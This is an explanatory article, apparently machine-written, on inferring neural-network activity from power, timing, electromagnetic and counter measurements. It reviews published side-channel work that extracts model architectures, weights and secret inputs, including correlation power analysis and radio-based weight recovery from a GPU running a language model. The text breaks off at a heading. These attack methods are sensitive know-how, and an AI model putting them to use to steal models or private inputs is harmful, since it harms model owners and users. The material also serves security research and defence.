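# Inferring which parts of a neural network are active from power, timing and hardware counters

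## What it means for a component to be active, and what can be measured from outside

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The many intermediate numbers it produces make up its internal activity, and whoever controls the software can record them exactly. The processor also draws current, radiates a weak electromagnetic field, takes a certain time and advances event counters, all of which can vary with what it is computing. Security researchers use the term "side channel" for a physical or timing effect that carries information about a computation but is not its output. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, Méndez Real and Salvador (2021) describe work from 2018 onwards that used side channels to recover the structure and parameters of networks running on small devices.

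Inferring a network's activity from power, timing and hardware counters resembles functional brain imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen rather than the firing of neurons, as Discover magazine explains. In both, a signal appears when some part of the system is "active", but that word can mean that the part ran, that it produced large values, or that it mattered to the result.

### The parts of a transformer

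Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings information from earlier tokens into the vector of the present one; the feed-forward block then processes each token's vector on its own. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write this compactly, with x_i for the vector that enters layer i and MLP for the feed-forward block:

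x_i′ = x_i + Attn_i(x_i)

x_(i+1) = x_i′ + MLP_i(x_i′)

The plus signs mean that both blocks add to the vector rather than replace it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

Here, a "component" is any separately identifiable part of a network, such as a layer, an attention block or a single unit. A unit, or neuron, is the smallest component considered. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total to produce its activation. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and sets all others to exactly zero. A feed-forward block contains thousands of units. One matrix multiplication computes their totals, and another combines their activations into a vector of the same length as the block's input. Recent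 models mostly use a slightly longer version, in which one set of totals acts as a gate on another. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that feed-forward blocks account for over two-thirds of the parameters and over 80% of the arithmetic in larger models.

A model built only from these parts is called dense. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model changes the feed-forward block: instead of one block, a layer has N smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router is usually a single matrix. It multiplies the token's vector x by that matrix, which gives one score per expert, and keeps the k experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is then a weighted sum over the chosen set,

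y = Σ g_i E_i(x),

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and the weights g_i come from the scores and add up to one. "Only the selected experts are executed", as Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, put it. The four models they studied show how small the selected share can be.

| Model | Parameters, total / used per token | Experts per layer | Chosen per token |
|---|---|---|---|
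| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion / 3.3 billion | 128 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 billion / 3.6 billion | 32 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16 billion / 2.4 billion | 64 | 6, plus 2 that always run |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7 billion / 1.3 billion | 64 | 8 |

The routing trace is the list of experts selected for each token at each layer. The expert load is a coarser record that gives only the number of a prompt's tokens that each expert processed. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) inferred expert activity from hardware in *MoEcho*. They point out that DeepSeek's MoE code reads a whole prompt at once and groups its tokens by expert, so an observer of the hardware can recover at most the expert load. When the model writes its answer, it handles one token at a time, so each token's experts are in principle visible.

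### Three meanings of "active"

Researchers use the word "active" loosely. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), a parameter is active for a token if it belongs to an expert that the router selected. Cetin and colleagues describe only a small fraction of hidden neurons as activated for any token, although an ordinary GPU computes all of them. Shemiranifar (2025), in *Void in Language Models*, calls a layer "unactivated" when it hardly changes the length of the vector passing through it, even though the layer has run.

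A component can be active in three senses. It is *executed* if the processor carried out its computation, whatever the result. It is *strongly activated* if its output values are large. It is *contributing* if changing or removing its output would change the model's answer. A component can be executed without being strongly activated, and strongly activated without contributing.

A unit can run and still output zero. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *BitSparse* that 92.7% of the feed-forward activations in Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model that uses a squared ReLU, were exactly zero. The share was steady across 256 batches of text, and the lowest was 91.8%. Their method uses the zeros to save memory during training, but the GPU still multiplies by every one of them. This is normal practice because skipping zeros gains little on a GPU. As *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse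 Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) explains, GPU threads advance in lockstep, so a thread that skips a zero mostly waits for its neighbours, and irregular memory access removes much of the remaining gain.

Cetin and colleagues, however, wrote GPU programs that skip the zeros. They trained models in which over 99% of the activations were zero and sped up the forward pass by up to 20.5%. The GPU still computes every unit's gate total, because only those totals show which units are zero, and it skips only the later multiplications. Many recent models use smoother functions than ReLU, which give small values where ReLU would give exact zeros, leaving little to skip.

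Later layers can also cancel most of a component's large output. Suppose one layer adds 50 to some direction of the residual stream and the next subtracts 40. A recording of the first layer alone would show a strong response, but only a fifth of it remains after the second layer. Patrawala and colleagues found a milder form of this in five of seven model families. Over about 100,000 tokens, the contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (a measure that runs from −1 for opposite directions to +1 for identical ones), and in some pairs of layers as low as −0.4. At −0.2, a later contribution of equal length cancels a fifth of the earlier one. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. Cancelled output may still be useful, because the next layer can use it before removing it.

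Some activations are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size in their layer. They start in a few early feed-forward blocks and persist through the middle of the network, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports earlier findings that deleting them can break a model, while replacing them with their average value can leave it working. These activations contribute heavily but can stay nearly constant from one input to the next, so detecting one from outside would reveal almost nothing about what the model was processing.

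Execution also differs from contribution in MoE models. Yoon and colleagues took correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and, for each token, replaced the router's choice of experts with 32 alternative sets of the same size. On 78.7% of tokens in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the choice hardly mattered. The model gave the right next token a probability of 99.6% with its own experts and 99.8% with the best alternative. On the 6.9% of tokens where the model was least sure, these probabilities were 40.2% and 60.6%. Yoon and colleagues sorted the tokens by how well the alternatives did, so the close agreement in the first group is partly a result of the sorting, and the share of tokens in that group is more informative. The alternatives also came from the 32 experts that the router had scored highest, so the experiment tested the effect of swapping plausible experts, not of removing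 them.

### Testing for contribution

Contribution is the hardest of the three to establish, even with full access to the software. The standard test is ablation, which means deleting or replacing a component's output, running the model again and comparing the results. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) applied this test to four models judging whether simple statements were true. One or two units per model accounted for between 52.7% and 56.6% of the effect on the verdict. Other units whose weights tied them just as clearly to words for truth and falsity had no effect on the verdict or pushed it in the wrong direction.

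A known weakness of testing a component by deleting it is that later components often seem to make up for the loss, so the test understates what the deleted component did. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later components were already opposing the signal, and that deleting it removes what they opposed rather than switching on anything new. For 68 of 81 downstream units and directions, they could fit a straight line between the strength of the signal and the response. This supports their argument, at least within the range of values that occur naturally and for units picked for their link to truth words.

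Whether a component counts as active also depends on which output is considered. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes skipping individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network considerably affected the prediction of the current token but had very little effect on later ones.

In the unmodified model, the layers Shemiranifar calls "voids" still run for every token. Skipping them raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 69.24 to 71.29 with about 30% of the layers in use, which is a striking result if it holds up. However, the same model's score on a yes/no reading test fell from 86.40 to 83.81. The criterion is also rough, because a layer that turns a vector in a new direction without making it longer would count as a void.

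### What a measure of work can and can't show

For a given number of tokens, a dense model performs the same multiplications in the same order whether the prompt is a poem or a tax question. Longer prompts require more work, but every layer still runs. An outside measure of work done, such as running time or the number of operations, can therefore show that layer 20 ran, but not that it was "in use" for the poem and idle for the tax question.

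One of the two ways around this is to look at systems where the work itself depends on the input, mainly MoE models. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) notes that these models, though often called sparse, rely on dense computations. Inside a selected expert, the GPU ordinarily computes every unit. Measuring the work can therefore reveal which expert ran, but not which of its units were active, as in a dense model.

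The other way is to use a signal that depends on the values being computed, not just the number of operations. Much of the power a digital circuit draws goes into switching bits between 0 and 1. An operation counter counts a multiplication by zero the same as a multiplication by a large number, but the two may flip different numbers of bits. Power may therefore be linked to activation, but only loosely, because switching depends on bit patterns rather than the size of the values. A four-bit register flips all four bits when it goes from 7 to 8 (0111 to 1000), but only one when it goes from 8 to 12 (1000 to 1100).

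Neither method by itself can show whether a component contributed to the model's answer. That depends on what the model would have answered if the component's output had been different, and a single run, however finely measured, shows only the answer the model gave. An outside signal can support a claim about contribution only when combined with an intervention or earlier knowledge of what the component does.

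### From activity to a sensor reading

A few lines of code can record which components are active, but an observer often has no access to the code and has to infer activity from measurements such as power draw. In their survey, Méndez Real and Salvador describe two such situations in security. A competitor may want to copy a commercial model whose details are secret, or an eavesdropper may want private inputs such as medical images. Defenders study the same signals to find out how much their machines reveal. Another reason, not taken from that survey, is that an inspector who has to verify what an operator's hardware is doing may not want to rely on logs produced by the operator's own software.

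Whatever the reason, the inference runs along a chain:

input → internal activity → hardware events → physical signal → sensor reading → estimate

An input produces certain activations and, in an MoE model, is routed through certain experts. The processor carries out this computation through instructions, memory accesses and bit flips, which draw current and take time. A sensor records some of this as a series of numbers. A statistical model, or a person looking at a plot, then uses these numbers as a proxy to infer which parts of the network were active.

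Something gets lost or mixed in at each arrow. The same activations produce different events under different software, as the zero-skipping programs show. Other jobs on the machine add their own events. Sensors average over time, so if one took a reading every 100 milliseconds while the GPU finished a layer every 0.1 milliseconds (round numbers, for illustration), each reading would blend a thousand layer executions.

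The signals are measured at different points between the computation and its physical effects. Performance counters are processor registers that count events such as instructions or memory accesses. They don't depend on measuring a physical signal, but they record only the kinds of event that the manufacturer chose to count. Running time needs no special sensor, but it gives only one number for everything that happened between two moments. Power depends on both the amount of work and the switching of bits, and is usually summed over a whole chip or board. An electromagnetic probe can pick out local activity because it can sit close to one part of a chip, but someone has to put it there.

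Physical presence isn't always necessary, however. Méndez Real and Salvador distinguish unintended leaks from readings that a device publishes on purpose, such as those from built-in power sensors, which software can collect remotely. NVML, NVIDIA's software interface for a GPU's power, temperature and utilisation, provides published readings of this kind.

### Reasoning back from a signal

The last arrow, from reading to estimate, runs against the direction of cause. Neuroscientists have a name for this step. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, described how often brain-imaging papers went from "this region lit up" to "this mental process took place", and analysed the practice under the name of reverse inference. He credits D'Esposito and colleagues with an earlier discussion, but his is the treatment that later writers usually cite; Henson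 (2006), in a companion paper, says that Poldrack "formalizes" the practice. As a matter of logic the step is invalid, because other processes may light up the same region. It can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

P(active | signal) = P(signal | active) × P(active) / [P(signal | active) × P(active) + P(signal | inactive) × P(inactive)]

The left side is the probability that the component is active given that the signal appeared. Suppose a component is active for 10% of tokens, and the signal appears in 90% of the active cases and 20% of the inactive ones. Out of 1,000 tokens, the component is active for 100, and 90 of these produce the signal. It is inactive for the other 900, and 180 of those produce the signal too. The signal therefore appears 270 times, and the component is active in 90 of those cases, so the probability of activity given the signal is 1/3. That is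 higher than the original one in ten, but a person who declared the component active at every signal would be wrong two times out of three. The absence of a signal is much more reliable evidence of inactivity, because the component is active for only 10 of the 730 tokens without one.

The result depends mainly on how often the signal appears for other reasons, which Poldrack calls selectivity. If the false alarm rate in the example falls from 20% to 2%, the probability rises from 1/3 to 5/6. Poldrack's test case was Broca's area, a brain region long associated with language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the area was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and 199 of the 2,353 that didn't (8%). If someone starts out thinking a task is 50% likely to involve language, seeing the area active should raise that to 69%. Poldrack called this a positive but relatively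 weak increase in confidence. Activity in a smaller region was stronger evidence, multiplying the odds by 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide, compared with 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide.

Poldrack described reverse inference as one more tool, though an imperfect one. Some readers took his argument to mean that all reverse inference is invalid, a conclusion that *When fixing problems kills personal development*, a later fMRI paper, calls too pessimistic.

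If "active" means executed, every component of a dense model is active with probability 1 before any measurement, and by Bayes' rule that probability stays 1 whatever the sensor reading.

Researchers who study artificial networks can measure the detection rate (90% in the example) and the false-alarm rate (20%) directly, whereas Poldrack had to estimate his rates by counting published studies, sorted into coarse categories. An experimenter who controls a copy of the network can record the activity in software and the signal from the hardware at the same time, then count how often the signal matches the software record, which serves as the ground truth. Security researchers do much the same when they first characterise a copy of the target under their full control, which they call profiling. Ding and colleagues collected the true expert activity for their experiments by adding recording code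 to the model. But the measured rates hold only for the machine, software and texts used to measure them. Even if the rates stayed the same, the signal would be less reliable for a component that was active less often. If the component in the example were active for 1% of tokens in actual use instead of 10%, the signal would be right about 4% of the times it indicated activity.

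## Recognising layers from power and electromagnetic traces

A trace is a series of sensor readings taken at short, regular intervals while a chip runs. Each layer of a network needs the output of the layer before it, so the layers run in a fixed order and appear in the trace in that order. Operations also differ in how long they take and how strong a signal they produce. A large matrix multiplication keeps much of a chip busy for a relatively long time, while an activation function such as ReLU finishes quickly. An observer who can distinguish these patterns can work out the sequence of operations from the trace.

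A trace most readily reveals the network's fixed structure, which is the number, type and size of its layers. In a dense model, that structure is the same for every input, so it doesn't reveal which units a particular photograph or sentence strongly activated. Far fewer experiments look for what changes with the input. In the survey *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) classified 27 studies of physical side channels in neural networks. Only five recovered anything about the input, and none of those five used a GPU.

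### Small networks on microcontrollers

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to reconstruct a whole network from its physical signals in *CSI Neural Network*. They used multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit reads every output of the previous layer. One had three hidden layers (those between input and output) of 6, 5 and 5 units. The networks ran on two microcontrollers, the 8-bit ATmega328P and the 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3, which compute one unit after another. They placed an electromagnetic probe close to the chip and connected it to an oscilloscope, and a signal from the chip marked when the computation started and stopped. They also opened the 8-bit chip's package to get a cleaner signal.

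The activation functions differed clearly in running time. Batina and colleagues took 2,000 measurements of each with random inputs (times in microseconds):

| Activation function | Shortest | Longest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Sigmoid | 152.2 | 222.1 | 189.1 |
| Tanh | 51.9 | 210.7 | 184.9 |
| Softmax | 724.4 | 877.2 | 813.7 |

ReLU only compares a number with zero, while the other three require exponentials and divisions. Softmax, which turns a network's final totals into probabilities, also processes all the outputs together. The timing ranges for sigmoid and tanh overlap and their means are close, so a single timing often couldn't separate them. Batina and colleagues told them apart by how the time varied over many inputs, because the pattern for tanh was more symmetrical around zero.

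Each unit appeared in the trace as a run of multiplications followed by an activation function, and Batina and colleagues could count the units by eye. The boundaries between layers were much harder to see because every layer repeats the same pattern. Sixteen units in a row look much the same whether they form one layer or three. Batina and colleagues could infer the boundaries from small features in the trace, but only with low confidence. The trace showed the order of the units, but sorting them into layers required a second method.

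### Correlation power analysis

That method, correlation power analysis, comes from research on breaking encryption. When a chip combines an unknown number with known ones, the method recovers the unknown number by predicting the switching activity that each possible value would cause.

The prediction usually uses the Hamming weight, the number of 1 bits in a value. The four-bit value 0111 (seven) has a Hamming weight of 3, and 1000 (eight) has a weight of 1. On the microcontrollers in this experiment, the data wires reset to zero before each instruction, so the Hamming weight of the next value equals the number of bits that switch. Where the wires or registers still hold an earlier value, researchers instead use the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ between the old and new values.

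Suppose a chip multiplies known inputs by a secret weight that is either 1 or 3, and a sensor takes one power reading per product (the readings here are invented).

| Input | Product if weight is 1 | Hamming weight | Product if weight is 3 | Hamming weight | Power reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | 1 | 0011 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 0010 | 1 | 0110 | 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 0011 | 2 | 1001 | 2 | 20 |
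| 5 | 0101 | 2 | 1111 | 4 | 29 |

The readings have a correlation of 0.53 with the predictions for a weight of 1 and 0.99 with the predictions for a weight of 3, so 3 is the better guess. The evidence comes from how power rises and falls across inputs, not from any single reading. The method cannot distinguish a weight of 2 from a weight of 1, because doubling a binary number only shifts its bits to the left, which leaves the predictions unchanged. The survey by Horváth and colleagues describes the same ambiguity in real networks and reports that predictions based on Hamming distance can do better.

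Real weights have far more possible values. Batina and colleagues stored each one as a 32-bit floating-point number and tested candidates in steps of 0.01, using 1,000 traces per case. The correlations were not very high and were scattered over several clock cycles, but the correct candidate generally stood out. In one case that looked like a failure, the method returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. An error of that size would ruin the recovery of an encryption key but hardly matters for one weight. But errors build up in deep networks. In simulations for the 2024 survey, the same imprecision in the weights reduced accuracy more in image classifiers with more layers.

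Batina and colleagues used the same correlations to find the layer boundaries, identifying each unit's layer from the data it read rather than from when it ran. For each unit, they tested whether it multiplied the network's original inputs or the outputs of units they had already recovered. The hypothesis with the higher correlation gave the unit's layer.

### The magnetic field of a GPU's power cable

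A GPU computes many units at once, so nobody can count them in a trace, and the 2024 survey notes that even counting layers by eye is often impossible. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues used a trained classifier instead. They put a three-dollar magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of the GPU's power cable. The harder the GPU works, the more current flows through the cable and the stronger the magnetic field around it. Between operations, the GPU briefly idles while it waits for every core to finish, and the signal drops sharply. These drops divide the trace into steps, each of which is a single operation, such as a normalisation, an activation function, or a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights (a kernel) across an image.

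The training set held 500 networks with 70,933 steps in total. Profiling tools built into the programming frameworks recorded which operation ran when, and this record served as the ground truth. The sensor and the profiler ran on different clocks, so Maia and colleagues started each run with a short burst of heavy computation. The burst left a spike in the trace that they could line up with the profiler's record. They then trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a stretch of the signal forwards and backwards, to label each reading with the operation that produced it.

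The classifier correctly labelled 96.8% of readings from 64 networks kept out of training. That figure is somewhat inflated by convolutions, which take the most time and so produced about three quarters of the readings. The classifier identified 99.6% of those, but only 51% of the readings from sigmoid functions and 56% of those from tanh. These two functions finish so quickly that a sensor taking 47,000 readings a second catches few of them.

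Maia and colleagues corrected some of the errors with rules about how networks are normally built. They merged neighbouring segments with the same label. They also removed impossible orderings, such as pooling (which shrinks an image) before the activation function it should follow, and any activation function that seemed to last longer than the convolution before it. The recovered sequence matched the true one exactly for 40 of the 64 networks. On average, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to repair a sequence was 11.8% of its length.

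Separate classifiers then estimated the dimensions of each layer. Taken one at a time, these estimates often described a network that couldn't exist, for instance one in which a layer produced 60 numbers and the next expected 64. An optimisation program looked for whole numbers x_i as close as possible to the first estimates x_i*,

minimise Σ (x_i − x_i*)²,

on the condition that each layer's output fitted the next layer's input and that the dimensions within a layer agreed with one another.

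All these corrections add prior knowledge to the measurement, which helps only when the network is conventional. According to the 2024 survey, every published method for recovering a network's structure assumes a common design, including square kernels. Horváth and colleagues recorded a 1 by 4 kernel and a 2 by 2 kernel, both with four weights, and the traces were hard to tell apart at first glance, though their timing differed slightly. A method that considers only square kernels could report the 2 by 2 kernel when the 1 by 4 kernel was running.

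The classifier's accuracy also depended on the hardware. It labelled 94.5% of readings correctly when trained on one GTX 1080 and tested on another in a different computer. When trained on five other GPUs, it was 93.9% accurate on a GTX 1080, which was closely related to some of the five, but only 61.3% accurate on the older GTX 960. Other jobs on the same GPU also reduced accuracy, which fell below 50% as they approached half of the GPU's capacity.

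Maia and colleagues found that the signal depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, not on the data's values. Two photographs of the same size would therefore produce much the same trace, so the method can't show which units responded to either.

The magnetic signal also does not show whether a step contributed to the answer. As a possible defence, Maia and colleagues added extra convolutions, normalisations and pooling steps whose results no later layer used. The classifier labelled these steps easily, but the reconstructed network was wrong because the signal did not distinguish them from steps that contributed.

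### Recognising a model from slow readings

Recognising a model as a whole takes far less detail. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used the power and temperature readings that NVIDIA's own software provides to ordinary users, at about seven readings a second. During a single run of a small translation model on a laptop GPU, power rose to about 6 watts while the encoder processed the source sentence, then climbed in steps to about 20 watts while the decoder wrote the translation. Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute the steps to the growing amount of text the decoder has to process for each new word. With a convolutional network, power stayed flat at about 27.5 watts.

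In their main experiments, Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded each model during two minutes of continuous work on an A40, a data-centre GPU, which they let cool to 28°C before each recording. A classifier identified the model's family with an accuracy of 95% for eight language models and 91.25% for eight vision models. With other processes running, accuracy stayed above 89%. They also report 100% accuracy for architectural details such as the number of layers. However, they trained the classifier on 80 traces from each model and tested it on another 20 from the same model. The test therefore shows that the classifier can recognise models it has already seen, but leaves open whether it can infer the number of layers in an unfamiliar one.

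At seven readings a second, a two-minute trace combines many runs into an overall pattern of the model's workload. This pattern can help identify which of several known models is running, but it can't show how any of them processed a particular sentence.

### Weights recovered from newer GPUs

Correlation power analysis also works on GPUs when the probe is close to the chip. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) applied it to Tensor Cores, the matrix-multiplication units in NVIDIA GPUs. Their first target was a two-layer convolutional network on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a built-in GPU.

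Earlier work had predicted the power of a single thread, one of the many parallel strands of a GPU program. GPU threads run in groups of 32, called warps, so most of what the probe picks up comes from the other threads. Horvath and colleagues instead added up the predicted switching for all the results in a warp that depend on the same weight:

P = Σ HD(s_i, s_i′)

Here s_i is the value that a register held before the multiplication, s_i′ is the value that replaced it, and HD is the Hamming distance between them. In their network, 16 results computed at the same moment depended on each weight. They recovered all 288 weights of the first layer. The paper gives the average number of traces needed as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in another, but both are well below the millions that an earlier attack on a GPU's general-purpose cores required. They could also choose the network's inputs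 so that only one weight at a time affected the result. An attacker can't do this with a language model, because it turns each token into a fixed vector before the first layer.

The second target was a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, running on an RTX 4090, a large consumer graphics card. This time the sensor was a radio antenna, placed either 25 centimetres from the chip or a metre away behind glass. Horvath and colleagues assumed that seven of the eight weights in a calculation were already known and ranked 5,106 candidates for the eighth. With 2 million traces recorded at a metre, the true value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for a third. These results are far better than chance, but they cover only three of about a billion weights, and each depended on knowing the other seven weights in the calculation. The researchers describe the attack as a proof of concept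 without practical use so far.

Weights don't change from one prompt to the next, so recovering them doesn't show what is active for a given input. But the method works only because the field depends on the values in the registers, which do change with the input. Maia and colleagues had found no such dependence at the cable. Horvath and colleagues tuned their antenna to the GPU's clock frequency, where they expected the effect of the data to be clearest.

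### Testing whether a trace depends on the input

A language model makes one pass through all its layers for each token it writes, and these passes were clearly visible in the radio signal from the RTX 4090. An observer could count the tokens in a single answer and see that the first took longer than the others. This shows how many times the layers ran but not what they computed.

To find out whether the values themselves affect the signal, researchers usually compare two groups of traces, one recorded with the same input every time and the other with random inputs. At each point in time they calculate

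t = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n),

where s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the two groups and n is the number of traces in each. By convention, a t above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. When Horvath and colleagues ran this test on the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B with 50,000 traces, they found large peaks throughout. So the radio signal does depend on the input. But the test compares averages over thousands of runs, each of which processed 32 copies of the same input to strengthen the effect. It doesn't establish that anyone could read a single trace, and it doesn't say which units made the difference.

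A comparison of means can also miss a real effect. Suppose the readings at some moment are always close to 10 in one group, while in the other half of them are close to 8 and half close to 12. Both groups average 10, so t will stay near zero however many traces someone collects. Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA* (TVLA is the usual name for the test of means), propose the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the whole distributions. It pools the readings, sorts them from lowest to highest, and counts how many of the lowest i readings came from the first group. If the groups behave alike, this count, M_i, should always be about half of i. The test adds up the departures from half:

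A² = Σ (2M_i − i)² / (i(2n − i)), for i from 1 to 2n − 1

In the example, the first group's readings all fall in the middle of the sorted list, so the counts differ from half on both sides and A² grows with the number of traces. Mikulec and colleagues set the threshold at 11.18, which gives the same false-alarm rate as a t threshold of 4.5, about 7 in a million at each point in time.

They tried both tests on a microcontroller that computed one unit of a network for recognising handwritten digits. The program carried out the unit's 784 multiplications in a new random order on every run, a common defence because it moves the effect of any one input to a different place in each trace. Each group had 25,000 traces, and only one of the 784 inputs varied between the groups. In a representative comparison, the Anderson–Darling test exceeded its threshold at three points in time and the test of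 means at none.

Three points are weak evidence on their own, since Mikulec and colleagues tested 108,300 points and could expect about 0.7 false alarms at a rate of 7 in a million. Stronger evidence is that the Anderson–Darling statistic stayed above its threshold in all four of their comparisons once they had about 20,000 traces per group. They also used the two strongest points from each test in a correlation analysis of the unit's first weight. The correct exponent (the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale) rose to first place with the Anderson–Darling points, but not with the points from the test of means. That is a fairly modest result, because the range of weights they considered allows only 14 different exponents.

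### Reading a unit or an input from one run

The clearest evidence about an individual unit comes from its timing. *Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021) measured the power drawn by three kinds of microcontroller, including the ATmega328P that Batina and colleagues had used. Multiplications, additions and ReLU each left a distinct peak. On the ATmega328P, ReLU took fewer clock cycles when a unit's total was positive than when it was negative. The length of the ReLU segment in the power trace therefore shows whether the unit output a positive value or zero, and the segment's position shows which unit it was.

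Maji and colleagues used the difference in running time to recover weights, but it also shows whether a unit produced a value above zero on a given input or was merely executed. It does not distinguish large values from small ones. They kept the rest of the chip inactive during the computation, and the effect disappears if the program takes equally long whether or not the value is above zero. It is also hard to see how this could work on a GPU, where the threads of a warp advance together and a single unit has no running time of its own.

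Batina and colleagues recovered a network's secret input from a single trace, using known weights. Every unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the same input value by a different weight, one after another, so a single trace contains many measurements of the same unknown number. They cut the trace into one piece per multiplication and applied correlation power analysis to the pieces. They needed at least 20 multiplications for a reliable result, and they recommend the method for networks with at least 40 units in the first hidden layer.

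Someone who already has the network's weights only needs to recover the input from the trace. They can then run a copy of the network on that input, record every activation and use ablation to test which parts contribute. This method requires a chip slow enough for each multiplication to have its own stretch of the trace.

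## How the numbers being processed change a GPU's power and speed

A dense model performs the same operations for any two prompts of equal length, so a GPU's power draw can reveal which units are strongly activated only if it depends on the numbers being multiplied.

Experiments on several GPUs show that the numbers being processed change their power and speed, sometimes by a large margin, but the size of the numbers has little effect.

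### Where the numbers enter the power formula

A chip draws some power, known as static power, whenever it is on. The rest is dynamic power, which goes into charging and discharging wires and gates as bits change between 0 and 1. The standard formula for dynamic power is

P = α × C × V² × f

C is the circuit's capacitance, or how much charge its wires and gates hold at a given voltage. V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency in cycles per second. The switching fraction α is the share of the capacitance that switches in an average cycle.

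The chip's design fixes C, and its firmware (built-in control software) sets V and f. The numbers being processed affect dynamic power through α. A multiplier that receives the same inputs every cycle has nothing to switch, so it uses almost no dynamic power, whatever the values of those inputs.

The order of the numbers also affects energy use. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Efficiency in Neural Network Accelerator Using Operands Hamming Distance Optimization*, give the example of a chip that receives the two-bit weights 00, 11, 00, 11. Each step flips two bits, for a total of six flips. If the same weights arrive as 00, 00, 11, 11, only two bits flip. In a detailed chip simulation using weights from a trained image classifier, they found a strong linear relation between the number of flips and the energy used for arithmetic.

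Li and colleagues then changed the order in which the chip computed each layer's outputs. This alone removed 15% to 35% of the flips in the five layers for which they list results. Every unit still produced the same activation, so power can differ even when activity is the same.

### The same multiplication with different numbers

Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, measured the effect on an A100, a data-centre GPU. They multiplied two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices 100 times, using either fixed values (2.0 throughout one matrix and 0.5 throughout the other) or random values between 0 and 1. The GPU drew about 239 watts with fixed values and 398 watts with random ones, an increase of 67%. It also ran about 4% slower with random values, at 18.6 trillion operations a second instead of 19.4 trillion. This may be because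 its power draw was almost at the card's rated limit of 400 watts.

The effect was much smaller on a CPU. On 64 cores of an AMD chip, random values raised power by 19%, from 158 to 188 watts, and hardly changed the running time.

Bhalachandra and colleagues also filled half of each matrix with zeros and half with random numbers, and varied only the arrangement. Power rose as they spread the random numbers more evenly among the zeros. With the most even arrangement, the GPU drew as much power as it did with completely random matrices. They concluded that the energy used in arithmetic depends less on the values in a matrix than on how those values change from one row or column to the next.

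Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024), in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, varied the numbers more systematically. They used matrices of 2,048 rows and columns, the largest power of two that didn't regularly force their A100 to slow down. For each number format, the average running time stayed the same to within microseconds across all the experiments, while power changed by up to 38%. Their main findings were:

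| Change to the numbers | Effect on power |
|---|---|
| Wider spread around an average of zero | No significant effect |
| Larger average with the same spread | Can fall for floating-point numbers |
| Fewer distinct values | Falls |
| More similar bit patterns | Falls |
| Sorting the values | Can fall |
| More zeros among unsorted values | Falls |
| More zeros among sorted values | Can rise, with a peak at about 30–40% zeros |

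The first two rows are the most relevant to strong activation. Widening the spread around zero makes the typical number larger in magnitude, but it did not significantly change power. This is probably because computers store a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a string of digits. Doubling every number in a matrix adds one to each exponent and leaves the digits unchanged, so the amount of switching hardly changes.

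Raising the average value can even reduce power. Values between 997 and 1,003 share a sign, an exponent and their leading binary digits, so fewer bits change from one value to the next than with values between −3 and 3, which have much less in common. A layer full of large, similar activations could therefore draw less power than one full of small, varied ones.

Gregersen and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on three other GPUs. The trends were consistent on an H100 and a V100, and weaker on an older RTX 6000. Across their experiments, power tended to be lower when the paired numbers had similar bits or contained fewer 1s, though not always. They hypothesize that bit flips cause these trends. Power also sometimes shifted by as much as 10 watts when the cloud provider moved them to another machine, which they attribute to differences between individual GPUs. Anyone looking for a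 small effect of the data would have to make all the comparisons on the same GPU.

These results seem to contradict Maia and colleagues, who found that the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable did not depend on the values being processed. The findings probably differ because the contrasts tested here were more extreme. A matrix with one repeated number is about as different from a random matrix as it can be, while two ordinary inputs to a network may produce about the same amount of switching on average. Horvath and colleagues did detect the effect of the input in their radio measurements, but they compared averages over thousands of runs.

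### When the difference appears as time

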